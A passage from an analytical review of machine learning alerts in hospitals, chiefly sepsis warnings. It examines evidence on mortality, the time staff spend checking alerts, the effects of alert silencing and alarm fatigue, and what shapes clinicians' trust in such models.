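| Hard to recognise | 200 patients, 36 deaths | 300 patients, 54 deaths |
| Total | 600 patients, 76 deaths (12.7%) | 400 patients, 64 deaths (16.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 points lower in the confirmed group even though confirming had no effect. The difference is due to confounding, because clinicians confirm obvious cases more often and patients with obvious cases die less often. Comparing patients within each row would remove the difference, but that requires records of which row each patient belongs in.

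Henry and colleagues found differences of this kind at the same hospitals. They examined 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had answered within three hours. Clinicians dismissed the alerts for 712 of these patients. After adjustment for other factors, dismissal was 46% more likely for patients with an above-average severity score. It was 28% more likely for patients with at most one of three typical signs (high lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature). Severely ill patients are more likely to die however clinicians respond to the alert, so having more of them in the unconfirmed group makes its outcomes look worse.

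The clinicians differed as well. They were about half as likely to dismiss an alert in the emergency department as elsewhere, and a third less likely if they had answered another alert in the past 30 days. They were about 20% more likely to dismiss one in the evening and at night. Doctors who answer alerts promptly may also be quicker to examine patients and order antibiotics when there is no alert.

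Henry and colleagues examined whether prompt responses to alerts were associated with faster treatment in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00). This estimate was adjusted for age, severity, chronic illness, typical signs of sepsis, other diagnoses, time of day, how busy the unit was and the clinician's experience with TREWS. The unadjusted difference was 1.90 hours, so these factors explain very little of it.

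That is reassuring only about the factors they measured. Records don't show how ill a patient looked at the bedside, or whether the doctor already suspected sepsis. Leaving out patients with an earlier antibiotic order removes the clearest cases of prior suspicion. But if a doctor decides on antibiotics before opening the chart, then confirms the alert and places the order, the case still counts as a success for the alert. Henry, one other author and the university are also entitled to income from a company that licenses the technology, which is another reason to want independent results.

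A randomised trial avoids the problem because its comparison does not depend on who answered, but such trials are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of machine learning sepsis warnings in emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies had measured real-world outcomes. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not establish that more patients survive.

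*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it can't remove any bias the studies share.

### Mortality before and after COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues compared all 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before COMPOSER went live with all 1,152 in the 145 days after, rather than comparing answered with unanswered alerts. They used a statistical model of the earlier months to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER. The model accounted for trends over time, the season, how busy the departments were and the patients' age, sex, other illnesses, severity and COVID-19 status.

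| Outcome | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER (95% interval) | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Change in organ failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 (3.6 to 3.8) | 3.56 |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7% to 34.2%) | 31.8% |

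The reported 1.9-point reduction in mortality, equal to 22 more survivors, is the difference between expected and observed mortality. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points between the two periods, and a simple comparison of them is compatible with anything from a rise of about 1.1 points to a fall of 2.7. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from the estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, because the later period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but the study had no department without COMPOSER during the same months to check this estimate. The reduction was also significant at only one of the two hospitals.

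About 7.2 patients a day met the definition of sepsis before the change and 7.9 a day after it, while deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. Winter may have brought more sepsis, in which case a steady number of deaths is a good result. Or the alert may have prompted staff to take cultures and give antibiotics in milder cases, which then met the definition and lowered the death rate without reducing the number of deaths. Organ failure scores and lactate levels at the onset of sepsis were the same in both periods, which makes the second explanation less likely.

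The number of alerts also seems too small to explain the number of lives saved. COMPOSER sent about 235 alerts a month, and about one in five was correct in earlier tests. If that rate held, the alerts covered only about 225 patients with sepsis over the whole period. About 26 of them would have died at the expected death rate, and the alerts would have had to save 22 of those 26. The patients with alerts may have been at higher risk than average, or the alerts may have been more accurate than in earlier tests. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which would have helped patients without an alert.

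The nurses' answers were meant to explain the benefit. Patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse said she would notify the doctor than when she left the alert unanswered. But they also received them about 13 hours sooner when she answered that she suspected no infection, though this difference just missed statistical significance. That answer is unlikely to have sped up treatment, so the patients whose nurses answered probably differed from the others or received closer attention. This is the same confounding as with TREWS, and it means the 20-hour difference is not reliable evidence that notifying the doctor caused faster treatment.

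The study did not look at patients without sepsis, so it cannot show how many received antibiotics they did not need.

### A ventilation alert in intensive care

Intensive care has less evidence of this kind. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 studies of models that use vital signs, seven of them set in intensive care units. Only one of the 24 was prospective, and it was set outside intensive care. The seven intensive care studies were retrospective, so clinicians had no opportunity to confirm or dismiss alerts during care.

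In *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation*, Knighton, Kuttler and colleagues (2022) tested an alert during patient care in the adult intensive care units of 13 Intermountain Healthcare hospitals in the United States. The alert concerns acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which injured lungs fill with fluid. Lung-protective ventilation, which uses smaller breaths and carefully matched pressure and oxygen, improves outcomes for these patients.

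The tool mostly uses fixed rules, but one step uses a language-processing model. When a new blood oxygen result or chest X-ray arrives, the rules check whether oxygen levels are low for the amount of oxygen given. The model then reads the X-ray report for signs of fluid in both lungs. If the patient meets both criteria, the software checks the ventilator settings and alerts the doctor or advanced practice provider only if the settings depart from the protective protocol. This last check prevented an estimated 41% of alerts.

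The clinician can follow the advice, answer that the patient does not have ARDS, or give a reason why the protocol would be unsafe. Either of the last two responses permanently silences the alert for everyone treating that patient, so colleagues who might disagree may never learn of it. The alert stays silent even if the patient develops ARDS later.

The researchers tested the detection step against expert adjudication in 73 intubated patients. It flagged 87% of the patients with ARDS and 66% of those without it. Its positive predictive value was 0.62. The figures imply that about 55% of the patients had ARDS, so flagging everyone would have given a value of about 0.55. The AUROC was also 0.62, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.74, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. Knighton and colleagues consider this performance good enough for the tool's purpose, because protective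 ventilation carries little risk for patients without ARDS and only 38% of the false positives led to an alert. Their argument for using the tool is fair, but it would not justify using it to diagnose ARDS.

Clinicians' actions varied with what the alert recommended. Over a year, the tool sent 2,876 alerts containing 3,281 recommendations, and staff followed 48% of them, usually within two hours.

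| Recommendation | Number | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the combination of pressure and oxygen | 1,918 | 71.5% |
| Reduce the size of each breath | 244 | 16.0% |
| Start both computerised ventilation protocols | 608 | 5.9% |

The researchers counted a recommendation as followed if the patient's treatment changed in the recommended direction, whatever the clinician had answered. Staff adjust pressure and oxygen often, so some of those changes would have happened anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. Events produced an average of 6.3 alerts each, so a single adjustment may have counted several times.

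Clinicians were less positive about the alert in a survey than might be expected from the 48%. Of the 158 invited, 53 replied, and only 22 of these had received an alert. Ten of the 22 agreed that it gave them diagnostic information, seven that it helped with decisions about ventilation, and eight that acting on it improved care. None said that it shortened the time to diagnosis. These answers fit the pattern of responses to the alert, which seems to have worked mainly as a reminder to adjust settings for patients already on a protocol.

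### A dismissal followed by sepsis ten hours later

At 8:00 an alert warns of sepsis in a patient recovering from bowel surgery. The doctor finds her awake and comfortable, with a normal temperature and blood pressure, and dismisses the alert. At 18:00 she develops sepsis. Whether the dismissal was correct depends on whether the alert was meant to detect sepsis already present or to predict it within, for example, the next 12 hours.

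A TREWS alert prompts the clinician to say whether the patient has sepsis now, and at 8:00 the right answer was no. Henry and colleagues could still count that answer as an incorrect dismissal. Their analysis included patients later identified as having sepsis if a clinician answered within three hours and the patient both started antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert and stayed on them for at least four days. This patient could easily meet those conditions, so some of the 712 dismissals they analyzed may have been accurate when the doctors made them.

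COMPOSER predicts sepsis within four hours. By that standard, the 8:00 alert was a false alarm and dismissing it was right, even though the patient developed sepsis later. With a 12-hour window, the same alert would count as correct.

The dismissal, though reasonable in the morning, could also do harm later. After a nurse answers that she suspects no infection, COMPOSER sends no further alert about that patient for eight hours. In this case it would send none until 16:00, missing the first half of the four-hour warning period before the sepsis began at 18:00.

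None of this shows whether the doctor made a good decision. To judge that, independent doctors would have to read the chart only up to 8:00, because anyone who knows about the sepsis will find warning signs in the morning's notes. They would also need to know what the doctor did after the alert. Dismissing it is good care if the doctor has examined the patient and asks the nurse to repeat the observations every hour, but not if the doctor dismisses it from another room, and the log entry is the same in both cases. An extra answer, such as "no sepsis now, check again in two hours", would distinguish them and give the team a reason to return to the patient. Some cases would still involve no error, because if the join in her bowel began to leak at 14:00, no examination at 8:00 could have detected the infection.

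## The time and attention that checking takes

An alert takes a clinician's time and attention even if she answers it with one click. If a sepsis alert interrupts a nurse while she is working out an infusion rate, she spends a few minutes examining the patient and may then have to start the calculation again. For the rest of the shift, she also has to keep in mind that the patient she found well could still deteriorate. The time, interruptions and mental effort involved don't always rise and fall together. *Methods and Instruments to Measure ICU Healthcare Professionals' Workload* (2026), the protocol for a review of technology in intensive care, similarly divides workload into the time a task takes, the rate of actions within it and its mental demands.

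Labelling, the four-hour inspection in Münster and the 20-minute survey in San Francisco each took up clinicians' time once, before launch, but alerts continue to take up their time for as long as the model runs.

Observers or software can record how long checking takes, but researchers often ask staff to estimate it instead. Researchers usually measure interruptions by counting alerts, which doesn't show whether anyone had to stop work. Many measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration, each from 0 to 100. *Workload, missed nursing care, ethical climate, and work interruptions*, a study of emergency nurses, classifies an average of 50 or more as a high workload.

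In intensive care, researchers have mostly counted alerts, often in simulations on stored records. *A new global and comprehensive model for ICU ventilator performances evaluation* (2017) used the NASA index, but applied it to ventilators. None of the studies discussed below measured how much time or mental effort intensive care staff spend on a machine learning model's alerts.

### A day's alerts in a 20-bed unit

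Suppose a model scores 20 beds every hour, making 480 predictions a day, and about 10 of them (2%) come shortly before an event such as sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80%, the model gives about 8 true alerts. With a specificity of 90%, it also gives 47 false alerts from the other 470 predictions. The positive predictive value is 8 out of 55, or about one in seven. If each check takes five minutes, the unit spends about four and a half hours a day on checks, or roughly 35 minutes for every true alert.

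| Invented scenario | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 47 | 14% | 4.6 hours |
| Events half as common | 4 | 48 | 7% | 4.3 hours |
| Higher threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 97%) | 6 | 14 | 29% | 1.7 hours |

When events are rarer, checking takes about as much work, but only half as much of that work is useful. A higher threshold saves nearly three hours of checking a day but misses two true alerts.

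The burden also depends on who does the checking. The work takes about 14 minutes per bed per day if the bedside nurses share it, but a dedicated review nurse would spend more than half of an eight-hour shift on it.

The five minutes are an assumption. A glance at the chart might take one minute, and an examination with new blood tests much longer. The calculation also counts every alert as a separate task, although many are repeats. If the model predicts sepsis within six hours, six of the 10 predictions that precede an event can come from one patient, so the eight true alerts may concern only two patients. A nurse who examined a patient at 9:00 probably won't need another five minutes at 10:00, but the second alert still interrupts her.

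Repeat alerts are common in practice. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes an automated sepsis alert in a paediatric intensive care unit that sent 895 alerts about 406 children between November 2019 and January 2020. Of these alerts, 54% were repeats.

*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before developers train the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit accepts at most two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be actionable. The model in the first row of the table misses both limits by a wide margin. The proposal is sensible because the unit decides how much checking it can do before anyone has a model to defend. Two alerts a day could be enough for a unit with two cases if each patient triggered only one.

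### Silencing repeated alerts

The simplest way to remove repeat alerts is to silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, simulated this with a deep learning model that predicts sepsis within six hours. They trained it on MIMIC-IV and applied it to BerlinICU, a set of 40,132 adult intensive care stays at the Charité. On each dataset, they chose a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity and counted the hourly predictions above it, with and without a four-hour silence after each alarm.

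| Alarms per patient per hour | No silencing | Four-hour silence |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, patients with sepsis | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| MIMIC-IV, patients without sepsis | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| BerlinICU, patients with sepsis | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| BerlinICU, patients without sepsis | 0.55 | 0.14 |

At the Berlin rate, 20 patients without sepsis would set off 264 alarms a day, or 67 with silencing. Checking those 67 at five minutes each would still take more than five and a half hours. The model transferred poorly to Berlin, where its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.84 on MIMIC-IV, so keeping the sensitivity at 80% produced many more false alarms.

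Silencing cut the alarms by about three-quarters in all four groups. A patient whose risk stays above the threshold goes from one alarm an hour to roughly one every four hours, so the rule itself should produce a reduction of about this size. Because the alarms fell by the same proportion in patients with and without sepsis, the remaining alarms were no more selective. Do and colleagues report how many alarms remained, but not how many cases of sepsis those alarms would have caught in time.

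A second study from 2026 suggests that this omission matters. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which ran silently in the emergency departments and wards of three Boston-area hospitals during 31,951 stays in 2024. When the researchers counted each stay once, by its highest score, AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also simulated muting all alerts for eight hours after each one, AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

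Tuttle and colleagues think the likely reason is that early false alerts suppressed later useful ones. In their hospitals, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with less than 3% afterwards, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. An alert on arrival could therefore suppress later alerts during the hours when sepsis was most likely to start.

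Both results can be true, because Do and colleagues counted alarms while Tuttle and colleagues measured accuracy. Silencing can only reduce the number of alarms, but its effect on accuracy depends on which alarms it removes, and that depends partly on how long the silence lasts. Suppose the Berlin model gives an alarm seven hours before sepsis begins, one hour too early to count as correct. A four-hour silence ends three hours before the sepsis, leaving half of the six-hour warning period. In the Boston analysis, an alert nine hours before sepsis is also one hour too early, but the eight-hour mute ends one hour before the sepsis, when almost the whole warning period has passed.

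The figure of 0.53 needs careful reading because the preprint's methods section doesn't say whether a muted hour counted as a negative prediction or was dropped from the analysis. Muting changes only what staff would see, not the model's scores. More importantly, an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false, but it could still lead a nurse to watch the patient more closely. Muting does the most harm if the nurse dismisses that first alert and thinks no more about it.

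Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied locally tuned versions of the same Epic model across 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters in four American health systems. In their simulation, an eight-hour silence also substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of patients with sepsis, staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, checking would take roughly two to three hours per case. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing to reduce the burden, but warn that it "cannot improve alert accuracy".

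A hospital can avoid some of the harm by choosing what triggers a pause in alerts. In these simulations, every alert triggered one, whether or not anybody had looked at the patient. COMPOSER's eight-hour pause begins only after a nurse answers that she suspects no infection, so it at least reflects somebody's judgement. The software could also end the pause early if the risk rises sharply. Hospitals should measure sensitivity and warning time with the pause switched on, whichever rule they choose. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) included the pause in its evaluation in paediatric intensive care. It simulated alerts with no pause, a 12-hour pause and a 24-hour pause, and compared them with the unit's existing warning tool.

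### Alarm fatigue

Model alerts arrive in units where monitors already sound all day. When most alarms are false or need no action, staff become less responsive and may ignore or silence one that matters, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), a field study in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, all 14 participants raised alarm fatigue when discussing the introduction of AI. One estimated that 85% of alarms were false and felt ethically obliged to check every one.

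An older, rule-based tool shows how hard it is to reduce this load. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, studied a 56-bed medical intensive care unit for two months before and two months after it installed Alarm Advisor. The software makes no predictions, but if a nurse silences the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or the patient's reading is outside the alarm limit for more than 20% of that time, a window on the monitor gives the nurse the option to change the limit.

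The alarms that the software targets fell by 4.7%, from 3.82 to 3.64 per bed per hour. Alarms for arterial pressure fell by 15.9%, for breathing rate by 11.8% and for heart rate by 9.3%, but those for oxygen saturation hardly changed. In a 20-bed unit, the overall reduction would mean about 86 fewer of these alarms a day, out of about 1,830. The 55 daily alerts in the earlier calculation would offset more than half of that reduction.

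The nurses' survey gives a mixed picture of the time involved.

| Nurses' answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least 20% of their time on alarms that need no action | 63.6% | 41.9% |
| Alarms disturb their workflow | 66.7% | 45.5% |
| Saw an urgent alarm go unanswered at least sometimes in the past four weeks | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| Median minutes per patient per shift on unnecessary alarms | 20 | 20 |

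The first three changes were statistically significant, but the median number of minutes stayed the same. Nurses estimated all their answers from memory. Of the unit's 130 nurses, 66 replied before the change and 44 after it, but only 28 replied both times. A 4.7% reduction in alarms also seems too small to explain such a large drop in the share of nurses who felt burdened.

It's doubtful that the software caused even that reduction. Seventy per cent of the nurses who answered said they rarely or never saw its window, and the researchers could not count how often it appeared. The second period fell in winter, when patients were sicker and may have set off fewer false alarms because they moved less. The study had no comparison unit, and two of its authors had links to Philips, which makes the software, or to another company. The study does at least measure both the alarms and the nurses' experience,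 which most evaluations of machine learning alerts do not.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how disruptive each one is. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed trainee doctors across a health system, not only in intensive care. Of the 67 who found the health system's sepsis tools unhelpful, half said that an alert that appeared when they opened a chart disrupted their work, and 69% said that patients with sepsis already had the right orders. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024) interviewed ten doctors and nurses, whose contact with the system ranged from once a month to ten times a day. More experienced clinicians, particularly frequent users, tended to find it intrusive.

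### Mental effort with and without a model

Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, searched for studies that measured workload or burnout with a validated questionnaire. They found 21, none of which lists an intensive care unit as its setting. Thirteen concerned software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, mostly in outpatient clinics, and these generally reported lower workload. However, clinicians already had to write notes, so this result is weak evidence about how alerts affect workload.

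Only three of the studies tested decision support. The closest to intensive care is a 2025 study of a sepsis model in a paediatric emergency department, with 40 clinicians and nurses. Their score on the NASA index rose from 43 to 57 with the model, and some researchers consider scores above 50 high workload. The other two studies were simulations in paediatric hospitals. In one, a decision aid roughly halved doctors' mental demand. In the other, the workload score was 57.1 with software for managing massive blood transfusion and 64.5 with paper guidance.

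The difference may arise because clinicians in the simulations used support for a decision they already had to make, whereas a sepsis alert often gives them a new one. Gong and colleagues suggest that the work of verifying alerts explains the increase, but they acknowledge that no included study measured that work with a validated instrument. They rate the evidence on decision support as very low certainty.

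Time and mental effort also do not always rise together. Gong and colleagues describe a German study in which radiologists' average reading time for prostate scans rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with AI, while their scores on the NASA workload questionnaire did not change significantly. The questionnaire alone would not have shown the added time.

Claims that models save intensive care staff work often rest on expectation. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) states that forecasting models "could substantially reduce false alarms", but it compares forecasts on stored records, with no clinicians responding to them. In *Humanizing care in the ICU* (2026), clinicians recommend AI for documentation and decision support, hoping that future tools will reduce their workload. Even an accurate forecast saves no checking time if the hospital leaves every existing alarm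 switched on. To show that a model saves work, researchers would have to count the old and new alerts together and time the staff who answer them, with and without the model.

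## What clinicians trust and why

Trust is a clinician's stated or measured attitude towards a model. *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) follows Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what clinicians do with the model's output, whatever they say about the model.

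Clinicians' trust in a model can differ from their reliance on it. Suppose a consultant checked a readmission model's prediction for every patient she discharged over the past year, but never changed a decision because of it. She may look only after making up her mind, the model may always agree with her, or the risk it predicts may never be high enough for her to keep a patient in the unit. She might still rate the model nine out of ten in a staff survey, which would suggest that it is useful even though it made no difference to her patients' care. Conversely, a junior doctor who doubts the model might still follow it overnight because no senior colleague is free.

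*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) describes trust calibration as matching clinicians' trust to how well a system performs in practice. If one in five sepsis alerts is correct, a nurse who expects that rate has low but well-calibrated trust, while a nurse who expects four in five to be correct trusts the model too much. A survey that reports only how many staff trust AI doesn't show whether their trust is well calibrated.

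### Surveys with opposite headlines

Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, cite a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals disagreed, or were unsure, that AI is reliable enough to use in decisions. The survey comes from *Moving towards clinical use of artificial intelligence in intensive care medicine* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2022). Abgrall and colleagues suggest that the doubts may reflect the novelty of AI or distrust of models whose workings nobody can see. But they do not say how many respondents disagreed and how many were unsure, and some of those who were unsure may simply lack experience with AI.

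*Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026), a later publication, seems to show the opposite, with 92.7% of 510 respondents expecting AI decision support to help them make reliable treatment choices. Part of the difference may come from the answer options. Theilen and colleagues offered three levels of agreement and three of disagreement, with no neutral option, and counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. An unsure respondent could therefore have counted towards the 92.7% in this survey and the 71% in the other.

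Both figures come from answers that Theilen and colleagues collected between January and July 2023, so they don't show what staff think in 2026. Only two respondents mentioned generative AI such as ChatGPT. A European professional society emailed the survey to almost 39,000 people, so those who completed it were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Only 49% of respondents were certified in intensive care.

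Most respondents (94.7%) were willing to use AI decision support, but 68.4% would refuse a system whose rules were not transparent and reproducible. At least 63% must have given both answers, so general willingness is a poor guide to whether staff would accept a particular model, especially one they cannot interpret.

McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024), in *Building a house without foundations?*, interviewed 59 intensive care professionals from 24 countries in 2021 and 2022 and also found generally positive views.

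### Physicians' views before a discharge tool arrived

Van der Meijden, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, surveyed physicians about Pacmed Critical, a machine learning tool that predicts the chance that a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge. They sent the survey to 93 physicians at two Dutch academic hospitals in 2021, before either hospital's physicians had worked with the tool in routine care, and 64 replied. The survey also forms a chapter of van der Meijden's (2025) thesis, *Leveraging AI-based prediction in perioperative and critical care*.

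Of these physicians, 92% agreed that a discharge tool could be valuable, and 91% were willing to look at its prediction before deciding. Only 41% agreed that AI understood their work well enough to support them. The physicians also stated what level of predicted risk would change their decision.

| | Leiden | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who replied | 33 of 40 | 31 of 53 |
| Would postpone discharge at or above (median) | 40% | 20% |
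| Would accept discharge at or below (median) | 20% | 10% |

The researchers had not told the respondents that only about 5.3% of patients die or return, or that the tool's predictions cluster around that figure. A physician who waits for a 40% risk before postponing a discharge would therefore rarely postpone one because of the tool, even if they trusted it and consulted it every morning. Van der Meijden recommends training physicians to interpret the predictions, which would address this problem better than raising their trust.

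Physicians may also fully trust a prediction and still have good reasons not to act on it. Several said they would accept a high risk of readmission if the discharge freed a bed for someone such as a liver transplant patient.

### The bacteraemia simulation

Katzburg and colleagues measured what physicians thought of a simulated machine learning system and how they responded to its predictions of bacteraemia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. Forty-seven physicians from critical care specialties in five Israeli hospitals each read three patient cases and explored the data on screen. For each case, they then requested the system's prediction, which was always correct, and said whether they agreed with it.

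The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to three versions of the screen, with 15 or 16 in each group. All three versions showed the same trend charts but otherwise differed.

| Version | Values shown beside the charts | What the physician did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ten variables most important to the model | Read them |
| 2 | Measurements doctors normally use, with normal ranges | Read them |
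| 3 | The same measurements as in version 2 | Typed in the patient's values first |

The researchers called the information in version 1 "nonrelevant" because doctors do not usually use those variables to assess a patient. Comparing versions 1 and 2 tests relevance, and comparing versions 2 and 3 tests interactivity.

Researchers counted how often each physician agreed with the predictions, from zero to three times. The physicians then completed questionnaires with seven-point scales. Fourteen items measured trust, covering whether the system seemed understandable, competent and reliable. Other items covered how relevant the information was and how interactive the system felt.

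The version of the screen did not affect how often physicians agreed with the predictions. Those who saw familiar measurements reported more trust than those who saw the model's variables, but the difference was borderline significant (P = 0.05). Typing in the values did not raise trust. Katzburg and colleagues suggest that physicians may have found the task dull or redundant.

Physicians who rated the information as more relevant or the system as more interactive also trusted it more (P < 0.001 for both). These associations are strong but provide little evidence about design, because each physician gave all their ratings in one sitting, and one who liked the system may well have rated everything about it highly. The screen's estimated effect on trust (2.7 points on a seven-point scale) is also hard to interpret, because the analysis adjusted it for these ratings, which the screen could have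 influenced.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. The physicians did not record their own diagnosis before they saw the prediction, so a physician who agreed three times may have changed her mind each time or not at all. Because every prediction was correct, the study cannot show whether a screen that raises trust also makes physicians accept wrong predictions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation that tests whether clinicians spot unsafe advice.

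### What clinicians want from an explanation

In the Dutch survey, 89% of physicians considered it important to see which factors contributed to a prediction. Yet in the bacteraemia simulation, showing the model's most important variables seems to have lowered trust. Physicians may want reasons but lose confidence when those reasons involve measurements they do not use. The screen with the model's variables also lacked the table of familiar measurements, so trust may have fallen only because that table was missing.

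In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) asked three resident doctors and four nurses, but no consultants, at a Bristol hospital what explanations should contain. The group interviews lasted about 35 minutes and used invented patients instead of a working model, so the results describe preferences, not reactions to real predictions.

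The participants wanted evidence that would help them reach their own conclusion. One doctor would trust a system that listed the factors supporting discharge more than one that kept declaring a patient ready for discharge. Another worried that seeing three suggested options would stop them from thinking of a fourth. The participants also wanted a short summary, with more detail a click away, in software they already used. One suggested grouping the reasons by organ system, as they already did when working through a patient's chart.

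The clinicians stressed that charts leave out what staff learn by standing at the end of the bed. A patient with delirium, for example, may have good vital signs but need constant help to stay safe. One doctor said the team would "respectfully ignore" a suggestion that did not fit the patient, and did not expect this to cause a problem with trust. Counting every rejected suggestion as distrust would misread that doctor's behaviour.

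Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024 and showed them a prototype of a model that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Its predictions were correct, but two methods of explaining them gave different reasons. For one patient, one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm as the main factor, while the other did not list that sign.

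The clinicians were not greatly concerned about the mismatch, provided the prediction was accurate. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would then examine the patient and find the cause. Relying on a poorly explained prediction makes sense for an alert that only prompts somebody to look at the patient, but it would be riskier for treatment advice, because a doctor may need the reason to judge whether the treatment suits the patient.

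Twelve of the 14 clinicians linked trust to agreement between the tool and their own thinking. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, because a doctor who relies on it will trust a model that adds nothing to her own judgement and may distrust one that correctly contradicts it. Eleven also said trust develops through repeated use and seeing whether predictions turn out to be right, which is a better test if staff also hear about the cases the model missed.

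Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less as clinicians gain experience with it. But none of the participants reported using an AI-driven decision aid at work, so this conclusion is largely a prediction about how their trust would develop.

Abgrall and colleagues discuss arguments for and against explaining a model's predictions. One model of death in intensive care used a priest's visit as a strong predictor, and an explanation can expose such a fault before visiting habits change and the predictions fail. However, explanations that software generates after a prediction are approximations, and they may identify different factors from those the model used. Doctors also prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. Abgrall and colleagues conclude that explanations are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for clinicians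 to accept a model, since trust also depends on reliability, safety and fairness. The priest example is a good reason to inspect a model before use, but it does not show that every doctor needs an explanation with every prediction.

Trust may also depend on the decision being made. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues watched intensive care clinicians ignore, accept or partly adopt a model's advice on treating sepsis. A doctor might, for example, start the recommended noradrenaline but give only half the recommended fluid. The yes-or-no question in the bacteraemia simulation could not record such a response.

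*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports that critical care clinicians felt more friction when AI intervened in fairly standard sepsis decisions, such as giving fluids and vasopressors for low blood pressure, than in decisions with more room for judgement, such as how much fluid to give. Doctors may therefore dismiss correct advice as a nuisance if it tells them to do what they already planned. Seeing what other clinicians had done, particularly when there was a consensus, led many in the study to reconsider their first choice.

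### Does taking part in validation raise trust?

Researchers often recommend involving clinicians in developing and testing models, partly in the hope that clinicians will then accept them. The Dutch survey allows a rough comparison between Amsterdam, where two intensivists had helped develop Pacmed Critical and other clinicians had tested it as users, and Leiden, where the physicians had not been involved.

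The Amsterdam physicians agreed more strongly than the Leiden physicians that AI could support them (P = 0.006) and that a discharge tool could be valuable (P = 0.02). These differences were small, with a median answer of "agree" at both hospitals. The Leiden physicians attached more importance to seeing what contributed to a prediction (P = 0.03). The two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to consult the tool before a discharge.

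Involvement may not explain even these differences. A hospital whose doctors already like AI is more likely to help build such a tool. The response rate was also lower in Amsterdam (58%, against 83% in Leiden), so enthusiasts may have made up more of the Amsterdam sample. The survey compared whole hospitals rather than comparing physicians who had worked on the tool with those who had not.

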